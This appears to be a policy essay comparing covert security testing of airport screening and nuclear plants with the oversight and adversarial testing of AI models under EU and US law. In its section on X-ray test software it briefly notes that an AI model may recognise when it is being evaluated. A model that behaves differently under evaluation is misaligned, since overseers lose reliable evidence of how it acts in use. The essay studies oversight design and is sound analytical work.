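In 1996, the team planned 60 tests of checked-baggage screening in Frankfurt. Screeners missed the first 13 fake bombs, and the FAA suspended testing to give the American airlines there time to improve. When the team returned a few months later, screeners missed another 18, and the FAA ended the exercise early. After 31 misses in a row, the 95% upper bound on the screeners' true detection rate was still 9%, calculated the same way as the bound on a jailbreak's success rate, but the remaining 29 tests would have added little for the FAA's purposes.

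After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the team, alleged that managers had suppressed its findings to protect the airlines. He said, for example, that an airline manager in San Juan had told a colleague, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security," and that his own manager had ordered him to leave the remark out of his report. The colleague did not remember the remark, and Dzakovic's manager denied giving the order.

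Dzakovic also objected to a 1999 instruction to contact local FAA officials before testing machines that detect explosives. The manager said the team was wasting trips because the machines were often out of service, and that the officials never learned the exact test date. The failure rate was slightly higher after the change, which is evidence against tipping-off, although many team members had apparently ignored the instruction.

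The DOT Office of Inspector General (2002) found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. But it found that the red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence and that the FAA had not achieved lasting improvement. Headquarters received a report after every trip but did not track whether anyone had corrected the problems. It sent airlines letters of correction but usually did not copy the local offices that were supposed to follow up. The testers rarely heard what had happened after they reported a problem, and their job generally did not include returning to see whether an airport had improved.

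The FAA could fine airlines for failing a test only if the test followed standard criteria that the screening contractors knew in advance. The local offices' easy tests met this condition. The red team's tests best imitated a terrorist, but the agency considered their findings unsuitable for fines because the team's methods went beyond the criteria.

Inspectors who took over the covert testing after the attacks still found an alarming number of failures. In a letter to the president, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the program and created a substantial danger to the public. It accepted that the evidence did not show a cover-up, but pointed out that the danger to passengers was the same either way. Replacing managers might have been enough if they had hidden the reports, but neglect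 of this kind calls for deadlines, tracking and someone responsible for each repair.

The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) promised a system for tracking recommendations. It also kept all former red-team members out of its covert-testing office. The special counsel criticized this exclusion because the investigation had faulted managers, not testers. No manager had publicly answered for the failures. A tester who saw this could reasonably have concluded that reporting bad results was riskier than ignoring them.

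The same investigation examined software that tests screeners more cheaply by adding images of weapons to the X-ray screen. In early versions, the images appeared at fixed intervals, and sometimes they appeared with no bag in the machine or were larger than the bag. Screeners could learn when to expect them, much as an AI model may recognize an evaluation. The developers largely fixed these faults, but the investigators still thought the software could not replace covert tests that use real objects.

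### Covert tests after 2001

Congress created the TSA in November 2001 and made screening a federal job. This removed the airlines' commercial interest in fast, cheap screening, but the government now had to oversee its own work. Both the TSA and the inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), test the checkpoints.

Both kinds of test sometimes leaked. Defense Daily reports that during the inspector general's tests of airport access controls in 2006, TSA officials sent field staff details of the method and a description of a tester. The TSA was also slow to learn from failures. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the TSA record why screeners failed tests. Managers who don't know the cause of a failure cannot tell whether to retrain staff, change a procedure or replace a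 machine.

The best-known result became public in June 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover testers had got forbidden items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Government officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. Fortune (2015) described one test in which the tester set off a metal detector, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. If the 70 attempts were a fair sample, the true detection rate for such tests was probably between about 1% and 12%.

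TSA leaders had an established answer to results like these. John Pistole, a former head of the agency, had told Congress that the testers knew its procedures exactly and could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage, as ABC News recalled. This objection would be a good one against specialists with inside information, and AI developers could make a similar one about the UK institute's privileged access. It does not fit the 2015 tests well, because ordinary auditors without special knowledge or training carried them out, according to written testimony by the department's inspector general (Roth, 2015, *TSA*). Roth said they had tested eight airports of different sizes, found "layers of security simply missing", and got consistent results everywhere.

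The results should not have surprised the TSA, whose own covert tests had shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Roth's office had also found no improvement in checked baggage screening between 2009 and 2014, despite more than $550 million in spending over that period.

The 2015 finding did lead to quick action. Within a day of hearing the preliminary results, the secretary of homeland security summoned the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to fix the problems. The department moved the agency's acting head to another job, and Roth reported significant changes in training, operations and policy by November. He contrasted this response with earlier years, when the TSA had ignored similar reports.

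Screening had improved modestly at best when the inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that screening had failed more than half the time. When asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source said it was "in the ballpark". If both leaks are accurate and the tests were equally hard, screeners went from catching about one item in 23 to about one in five. The details are classified, so nobody outside the government can check whether the tests were equally hard.

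The TSA meanwhile rebuilt its testing program. GAO's *Aviation Security*, published in April 2019 after its staff had watched 26 covert tests, found that the agency had become better at running the tests but that its new process for fixing weaknesses had not fully worked. At a U.S. House hearing that year, a member noted that the TSA had identified nine vulnerabilities through covert tests since 2015 and had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. The agency may have made partial repairs, since "formally resolved" means that it had completed the whole process. The department afterwards made two changes that the FAA's red team had needed in the 1990s. According to the GAO, it set time frames for the main steps and required an "owner" to lead the work on each vulnerability.

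In June 2019, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) still described "persistent and troubling problems" in covert tests. The office had sent the TSA 136 recommendations on its security operations since 2014.

Screening may still be useful despite these failure rates. Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, quotes aviation professor Jeffrey Price, who notes that hijackings of American carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, when the government introduced universal screening. He accepts that screening was not the only cause. The security expert Bruce Schneier counters that the most important improvements after 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back.

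Price's argument is stronger than the failure rates suggest, because an attacker caught at a checkpoint faces arrest. If screeners catch one item in five, a group that sends three people through has about a 49% chance of having at least one caught (1 − 0.8³). Many plotters would not accept that risk. Someone whose jailbreak fails can usually try again a minute later, so an AI safeguard that caught one attempt in five would deter almost nobody.

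### A finding that 13 people could read

Price also told Rahmanan that he wanted more recent tests of airport screening. The inspector general had run one in 2025, but secrecy rules kept most details from the public, and the department's leadership restricted access to the most important finding much further.

On July 8, 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the rule that made passengers take off their shoes at airport checkpoints. The inspector general's covert testers found that checkpoint scanners could not screen shoes effectively. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari considered the finding so urgent that he sent Noem a special warning letter on August 26, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*.

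On September 18, the department limited access to the finding to 13 named people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on internal correspondence, reports that the list included three members of Congress but nobody from the TSA's leadership. The inspector general's staff therefore could not discuss the problem with the agency that would have to fix it. They issued their final report on November 1. The TSA had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do, but by March 2026 it had not done so, and the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved".

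The accounts conflict in places. Noem told Congress under oath that all the recommendations had been carried out, but Cuffari wrote that he had received no evidence of this. According to Duckworth's letter, the TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified that she had read the final report in November and agreed with it. She may have seen a version without the most restricted finding, or the restriction may have been looser in practice than the correspondence suggests. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that the department disputes the claims about the shoe policy.

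Keeping the finding from the TSA protected nobody. There was some reason for secrecy, because a terrorist could use the news that scanners miss shoes, but Noem had publicly announced the new policy, and terrorists can see that passengers keep their shoes on. The secrecy also let Noem, whose decision the test had called into question, control who could read the result. An AI developer has the same control when its contract with a tester requires its approval before publication.

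American law allows the secretary to stop an inspector general's work to protect national security, but she must give her reasons in writing, and the inspector general must then inform the president and Congress. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, passed on a letter from Cuffari about other obstruction by the department. In it, Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice. Restricting who can read a finding can have much the same effect as stopping the work, and the secretary has no duty to explain it.

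### Why some findings led to action

The four cases below differ in what the testers compared their results with, and in who could force a response.

| Case | Standard | Who could force a response | Later checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA red team, 1990–2001 | None that supported a fine | The FAA, but only through its easier tests | Rare | High failure rates continued |
| Covert tests, 2015 | Classified | The department's own leaders | New tests in 2017 | Fast changes, but screeners still failed most tests |
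| Boeing audit, 2024 | Approved production procedures | The FAA | Repeated inspections | Production limit, raised after 21 months |
| Covert tests, 2025 | Classified | The secretary who had changed the policy | None known by April 2026 | No formal response within the deadline |

The FAA's power over production seems to have mattered most, because the agency could withhold something Boeing badly wanted until the company improved. The inspector general can only recommend changes. In 2015, the secretary made up for that weakness by taking the findings seriously, but a different secretary ten years later did not. Oversight that depends on a willing leader is unreliable, and so is AI testing that depends on the developer choosing to respond well.

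A named standard helps because it defines in advance what counts as a failure. Boeing could hardly argue that a missed step in its own approved procedure was unimportant, whereas the FAA's lawyers would not let the agency fine airlines over the red team's findings. But a standard that specifies the test makes it predictable, as the tests with uncluttered bags show. A better rule would let testers attack however they liked and would set a standard for the operator's response. For instance, it could require the operator to repair any weakness the testers can demonstrate twice, or to justify a delay within 90 days.

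Repeated tests, unlike plans or promises, show whether a repair worked. The 2017 tests showed that the changes made in 2015 had not gone nearly far enough. But repeated testing cannot force anyone to act, and the red team reported much the same failures for a decade.

Publicity probably helped as well. The FAA had the same legal powers over Boeing before the door plug blew off, and the production audit followed that accident, which made headlines around the world. The press also reported the 2015 results before the official report was ready. There are too few cases to tell how much of the response came from legal power and how much from embarrassment, and accidents are in any case a bad way to draw attention to a problem.

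Before the MCAS crashes, the FAA already had detailed standards and the power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but the officials who would have used that power did not know about the change that made the software so dangerous. Any regulator that relies on a company's own account of its product therefore needs a rule requiring the company to report such changes, like the one Congress added in 2020, and a way to detect violations.

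## Nuclear power: mock attacks and safety review

American nuclear plants face one check that does not depend on the company's own account of its defenses. At least once every three years, mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to get past a plant's guards and reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has used these "force-on-force" exercises to inspect plants since 1991. It also reviews every reactor before granting a license. Both checks are compulsory, but the government has been scaling them back since 2025.

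### The threat a plant must withstand

A nuclear plant must be able to defeat a "design basis threat", a description of how many attackers it should expect, how well trained they are, and what weapons and tactics they use. The details are secret. The NRC first defined the threat in 1977 and made it tougher in 1993 and 2003. Wells (2004) reported in GAO testimony, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that the NRC considered the 2003 version the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be required to face. That version left out attacks from the air. Passing a mock attack is therefore evidence only about attackers up to a certain strength, just as a test of an AI safeguard is evidence only about attackers with the budget that the testers assumed.

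Nuclear plants used to face a mock attack about once every eight years. The NRC moved to a three-year cycle in 2004, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 made it mandatory. King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, quotes the law's further requirements that exercises simulate the defined threat "to the maximum extent practicable" and that the NRC mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The NRC must also report the results to Congress every year, in classified and public versions.

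### How a mock attack works

In a background paper for its commissioners, the NRC sets out the usual schedule, which includes two weeks of inspection at the plant:

1. In the planning week, inspectors tour the site, study its defense plan and play out attacks on a model of the plant. With advice from U.S. Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses.
2. Over the next two weeks, the mock attackers rehearse. The plant arranges for referees, known as controllers, and can object to anything in the scenarios that it considers unrealistic.
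3. In the exercise week, the attackers strike while a separate group of guards keeps protecting the real plant. Both sides fire blanks, and lasers register the hits.
4. Inspectors then judge the result and check whether the plant's own review identified its mistakes.

The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a complete target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel. Most of them are nuclear guards. The NRC (2004) told Congress that they would come from various plants, but never from the one under test, and would train in offensive rather than defensive skills. The first recruits took a three-week course and had to meet standards for fitness and knowledge of attack strategies. NRC staff expected them to return to their own plants after two or three years and teach their colleagues how attackers operate. The Nuclear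 Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, now manages one of the two teams, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other.

Through 2025, inspectors gave each exercise one of four grades.

| Grade | What happened |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved plan and protected the target set |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set but not all of it |
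| Ineffective | The guards failed to protect the target set |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise, such as serious errors by the referees |

Guards who win by improvising may also get an indeterminate grade, because the exercise is supposed to test the plant's plan and training. The rule is sensible because the guards on duty during a real attack might not think of the same thing.

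When an exercise reveals a serious weakness, the plant has to review it promptly and, where appropriate, take temporary measures while it works on a permanent repair. It might post extra guards at a gate until it can build a stronger barrier. An ineffective exercise also counted as a violation, but the NRC rated it "green", the lowest of its four levels of significance. That rating is mild for a simulated meltdown, but it is defensible because nobody was hurt and the plant had to fix the weakness. It also means that plants had little to fear from the formal penalty.

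### Results since 1991

Many plants failed the earliest mock attacks. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 57 of the country's 68 plants had faced a mock attack by 1998, and that 27 of them had failed to prevent a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC.

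The table compares that record with more recent years. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true failure rates reasonably consistent with each result.

| Period | Tested | Failed | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | 57 plants | 27 | 47% | 34%–61% |
| 2014 | 23 exercises or inspections | 1 | 4% | 0.1%–22% |
| 2023 | 35 exercises | 1 | 3% | 0.1%–15% |
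| 2024 | 38 exercises | 0 | 0% | 0%–9% |
| 2025 | 33 exercises | 2 | 6% | 0.7%–20% |
| 2023–2025 | 106 exercises | 3 | 2.8% | 0.6%–8% |

The 2014 figure comes from POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents*, which counts 23 exercises. About a third of the roughly 65 sites were tested each year, so 23 is more likely the number of inspections, each of which included at least two exercises.

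The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* lists 33 effective exercises for 2023, including a re-inspection, as well as one indeterminate and one ineffective exercise. In 2024, the NRC graded 34 exercises effective and four indeterminate. In 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The three-year failure rate is 2.8%, and leaving out the five indeterminate exercises would raise it only to 3.0%.

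The two failures in 2025 are weak evidence of decline. If the true failure rate were 3% per exercise, a year with 33 exercises would produce two or more failures about a quarter of the time. The public reports do not name the plants that failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same few plants fail repeatedly.

The share of plants that fail is higher than the share of exercises that fail, because each inspection normally included two exercises. At most three of the 55 inspections from 2023 to 2025, or about 5%, included an ineffective exercise. That is at the low end of Lyman's estimate that 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year.

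The fall from 47% of plants to about 5% is far too large to be chance, and plants achieved it against a tougher defined threat. Part of the fall may reflect a change in the test, since the NRC cut the exercises in each inspection from three to two in about 2014, giving plants fewer chances to fail. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in a plant's written plans.

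### What advance notice does to a pass

The NRC has traditionally given plants about 10 weeks' notice of an exercise, with good reason. A surprise attack by men who appear to be armed could get somebody killed, and the plant needs time to arrange a second group of guards and enough referees.

The drawback of advance notice is that a pass shows only how well the guards perform when they know the attack is coming. They can rest, practice and repair faulty equipment beforehand. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* cites a GAO finding that guards could predict the start of the exercise to within minutes. Brian also complained that some referees were volunteers from the plant with no security experience.

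A failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. Guards who lose after 10 weeks' notice would probably do no better on an ordinary night, but those who win might still have lost to a surprise attack. POWER Magazine contrasted the nuclear results with the airport screeners' failures in 2015, but the airport testers came without warning, and the magazine acknowledged that the two methods differ.

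Since 2000, the NRC has barred plants from adding guards or defenses for an exercise unless they write the change into their permanent security plans. But no rule can prevent guards from being more alert during an exercise than they may be on a quiet night. Wells described a guard who fell asleep on duty and another who falsified logs to show patrols he had not made. A mock attack announced weeks ahead would almost never catch either of them, but unannounced checks of staffing and alertness could, without mock attackers.

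### When a guard company supplied the attackers

Before 2001, the mock attackers could include guards from the plant being tested, according to *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (Rivera, Raspa and Mulley, 2006), a report by the NRC's inspector general. (Lyman, however, writes that the NRC provided the attackers in those years.) The NRC found in later trials that such teams did not always attack as skillfully as a credible enemy would. It considered hiring its own attackers, but decided in December 2003 to have the industry select and train them to NRC standards. Industry representatives had resisted a single national team because they feared it would become more capable than the defined threat.

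In June 2004, NEI gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants (30 of 64, according to the watchdog group POGO). Wackenhut would therefore often be testing its own guards, which gave it a reason to let them win. An NRC manager also wondered whether it might attack plants guarded by its competitors harder.

Wells told Congress that the arrangement raised questions about the attackers' independence, and cited a June 2003 mock attack on a government nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in which guards working for the same company had scored unusually well. An investigation by the Energy Department's inspector general indicated that they might have cheated, and perhaps had done so in many tests since the mid-1980s. They had allegedly studied the attack plans in advance, disabled the laser sensors that recorded hits, and parked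 trucks where they would get in the attackers' way.

NEI responded with three commitments. The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the head of its nuclear guard business. The team would recruit from all nuclear sites, including those that other companies guarded. No team member would attack the plant where they normally worked. Wackenhut added that NRC staff controlled and judged the exercises, and that any security company with the contract would have faced the same suspicion.

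Rivera and colleagues considered these steps reasonable but not a guarantee. Nobody could be certain that the two parts of Wackenhut were not sharing information about upcoming attacks. The commitments were voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them, and NEI's security director admitted that he had to take the chief executive's word about the reporting line. But the inspectors who watched the exercises had measures that seemed sufficient to detect irregularities.

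The NRC's commissioners had also chosen without seeing every option. In June 2003, the Energy Department had offered to supply the mock attackers, and Rivera and colleagues found that NRC staff should have included this offer in the paper they gave the commissioners. Accepting the offer might not have ended the controversy, because the department would probably have used a Wackenhut subsidiary, though that subsidiary guarded no nuclear power plants.

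One commissioner correctly argued that the old system, in which plants used their own guards as attackers, had been worse, but this shows only that the new arrangement was an improvement. The best protection was that the NRC chose the targets, approved the attack plans and placed its own observers at the exercise, none of which depended on Wackenhut's promises. Even so, GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* reported a lapse in protecting the scenario for one exercise that GAO staff observed, which may have helped the guards perform better. When an embedded AI evaluator has other business at the developer, people outside both companies likewise need to be able to watch the work.

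### Review before a license

Mock attacks test a plant's guards, but the NRC relies mainly on technical review to judge whether the reactor itself is safe. A company that wants to build or operate a reactor submits a detailed safety analysis, which covers possible accidents and the systems that would control them. NRC engineers send back questions, check important calculations, and publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation.

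The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards then gives a second opinion. The commission appoints outside experts in fields such as reactor physics and materials to four-year terms on the committee. Federal law requires the committee to report on every application to build or operate a nuclear power reactor, and to make its report public except where security prevents it. The committee cannot veto a license, so its influence depends on how good its arguments are and how embarrassing it would be to ignore them in public.

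Congress insisted on publication because of a dispute in 1956. An earlier version of the committee wrote in a letter that there was not enough information to show that the proposed Fermi reactor could operate safely at its site near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, withheld the letter from the public and granted a construction permit anyway. The next year, Congress gave the committee permanent legal status and made its reports public.

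The NRC can refuse a license, attach conditions to it or order an operating plant to shut down. It can refuse a license without showing that the reactor is dangerous. In January 2022, for example, it rejected an application from Oklo, a developer of small reactors, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems.

### A warning at Davis-Besse

The NRC found it much harder to stop a reactor that was already running. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina discovered dangerous cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August, the NRC asked other plants with similar reactors what they had done to look for such cracks. It wanted the plants at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

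Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's plant in Ohio, was among those at highest risk. The company wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16, 2002.

Workers who inspected the nozzles after the shutdown found that boric acid from a leak had eaten through about six inches of steel in the vessel lid, leaving a cavity the size of a football. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to contain the pressure, still held back the cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency systems to keep the core from overheating.

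Photographs from a shutdown in 2000 had already shown rust-colored deposits running down from the lid, and rust particles had been clogging air filters in the building around the reactor. NRC inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not recognize what they meant. The company had put off cleaning and inspecting the whole lid.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a desire to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the agency's decision to let the plant keep running. The report also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal test was reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the criticism. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the agency later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false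 statements to the NRC.

The delay lasted only about six weeks beyond the original deadline, and the lining held. But the NRC had agreed to wait without knowing about the cavity, so the outcome owed a lot to luck. Once the plant was earning money, the burden of proof had in practice moved from the company to the regulator. A regulator could face the same pressure over an AI model that millions of customers already use. It could resist that pressure by setting the inspection deadline in advance and making suspension automatic if the company misses it.

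### What the 2025 reforms change for licensing

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce what the administration considers unnecessary burdens. The agency must decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and those to keep existing reactors running within a year, unless the applicant causes the delay. The order also cuts the advisory committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and requires it to focus on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. The president cannot abolish the committee by executive order, because its duties are set by statute.

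The rule changes followed in 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July as possibly the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. Another proposal, in September, would remove the expiration date for approvals of standard designs, update the rules for reporting defects and minor events, and reduce routine reporting. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would keep strong safety margins while removing outdated requirements.

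While a safe reactor waits years for a license, an older, dirtier plant may run in its place. A committee that spends less time on familiar designs can also give more attention to new ones. An eighteen-month deadline does little harm if regulators are willing to reject applications that leave important questions open, as they did with Oklo. It becomes dangerous if they feel obliged to approve any reactor they haven't shown to be unsafe by then, which would repeat the mistake the inspector general described at Davis-Besse.

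Routine reports might record minor problems like the early signs at Davis-Besse, but inspectors already knew about some of those signs and missed their importance. This weakens the case against reducing reporting. The NRC could reasonably drop reports that nobody reads, but it should first check which of them have ever given early warning of a serious fault.

### Fewer inspections and company-run attacks

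The NRC is also reducing its security inspections. King's paper, written when he was the agency's executive director for operations, proposed replacing eight of its 11 security inspection procedures with two new ones. Under the old procedures, a plant's security inspections nominally took 287 hours a year, while the new ones would require a minimum of 149 to 170. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* argues that inspectors should assess a plant's security as a whole instead of working through a list of separate requirements. Lyman objects that some of the work will pass to inspectors based at the plants, who are already overworked and lack specialized security training. King acknowledged that they would need some training.

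Cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, although they produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC has some justification for the change, because the number of findings per cybersecurity inspection fell from 2.9 in 2023 to 1.6 in 2025. But in June 2025, the agency told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items in security inspections, which may explain part of the decline.

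By the start of 2026, the NRC had cut its own mock attacks from two per inspection to one and was more closely observing an exercise run by the plant. King recommended going back to two, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack. If a plant's guards would lose to one attack in four, one exercise has a 25% chance of exposing the weakness, and two have about a 44% chance. The commissioners kept the number at one. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that they also decided that, after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC should move to observing a single exercise run by the plant.

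Plants can already play a larger part in writing the scenarios, although the NRC still picks the targets and approves the final scenarios. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended this in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) because plants know their own facilities better than the NRC does, which should make the scenarios more realistic. That is true, but plants could also use this knowledge to write scenarios that avoid their weaknesses.

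NRC staff also planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many of the defined threat's features the attackers could combine. They argued that the limit would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private guard force. Some limit is sensible because no plant can prepare for everything, but the defined threat was already supposed to be that limit, and the companies being tested have an interest in a lower one.

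After the poor results of the 1990s, the industry proposed that plants test themselves while the NRC watched, and Lyman reports that the agency was on course to agree until September 11, 2001. In 2025, NEI again asked the NRC to stop running exercises. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the coming arrangement to professional wrestling, which is unfair to guards who take their work seriously. The NRC's own background paper supports his concern about conflicts of interest. It lists three protections against them, none of which applies when the agency observes a company-run exercise: independent attackers, standardized laser equipment and scenarios that the NRC develops itself.

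The commissioners told staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's laser equipment and mock attackers, and to present a transition plan by June 2028. The plan must also satisfy the 2005 law, under which the commission "shall conduct" the evaluations. Lyman considers the change legally dubious. The NRC could answer that observing and judging an exercise counts as conducting an evaluation, but it would find it harder to meet its duty to mitigate conflicts of interest unless it replaced the protections it gives up.

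The commissioners also approved a new way of describing results that focuses on learning and correcting weaknesses. Under King's proposal, the NRC would stop using the terms "effective" and "ineffective", and losing an exercise would no longer be a violation in itself. Groom expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. This has some merit, since a plant that fears a bad grade will argue for an easier scenario. King's paper acknowledged that the change could look like reduced accountability, and noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because it would have no formal outcomes to count. The public could then no longer calculate a failure rate or tell whether company-run exercises were easier to pass. The NRC could avoid this by dropping the penalty but still publishing how many exercises it held and how often the attackers destroyed a complete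 target set.

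## What AI developers are required to do, compared with aviation and nuclear power

Even after the recent cutbacks, every American nuclear plant must undergo a mock attack at least once every three years. No American law requires an AI developer to let outsiders attack its models. European law does require adversarial testing of the most powerful models, but the developer's own staff may carry it out. As of December 2026, nearly everything else developers had taken on was either a duty to publish information or a voluntary promise.

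### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure the models and the hardware they run on.

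Article 55 does not mention outside testers, a minimum number of tests or a passing score. A developer could satisfy the wording on adversarial testing by having its own red team attack each model and keeping good records.

The Code of Practice goes further, since its signatories agree to use outside evaluators who meet its conditions on expertise, security and confidentiality. But signing is optional. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, and could argue that a strong in-house team is enough. The Code is also temporary. Once the EU publishes a harmonized technical standard, a developer that follows it will be presumed to comply with the law on every point the standard covers. If the standard leaves out independent testing, developers could probably drop such testing without breaking the law.

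### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Its main powers are to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that these powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

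*Article 101* of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in revenue could owe up to €1.5 billion. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, or for withholding information, supplying misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

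Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when documents have not settled whether a developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. This is the closest AI law comes to a tester the developer does not choose. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, will advise the AI Office on testing.

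So far, the Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24 and reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's company represents AI developers before the Office, so he sees the process closely but has an interest in protecting his clients. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients above 30 but dates the requests to September 1. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported in August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

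The Commission has also threatened stronger action. On September 11, after journalists asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone or recalled a model. Because the law requires hearings, four months is too short to conclude that it never will.

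Staffing raises a more serious doubt. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect. METR has six evaluators inside Anthropic alone, so the European unit could match that effort at only six companies, and only if its staff did nothing else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

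People inside Boeing knew about the 2016 change to the 737 MAX's software when the FAA's key certification engineers did not. With 36 staff, the AI Office is unlikely to discover a similar omission unless someone tells it. The Commission has launched a secure reporting tool for employees of AI companies.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to check those risks and the safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer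 could lawfully report that none were. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework promises outside testing of every new model, skipping a test is a violation, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law therefore makes some voluntary promises legally binding, which also gives developers a reason to word them vaguely.

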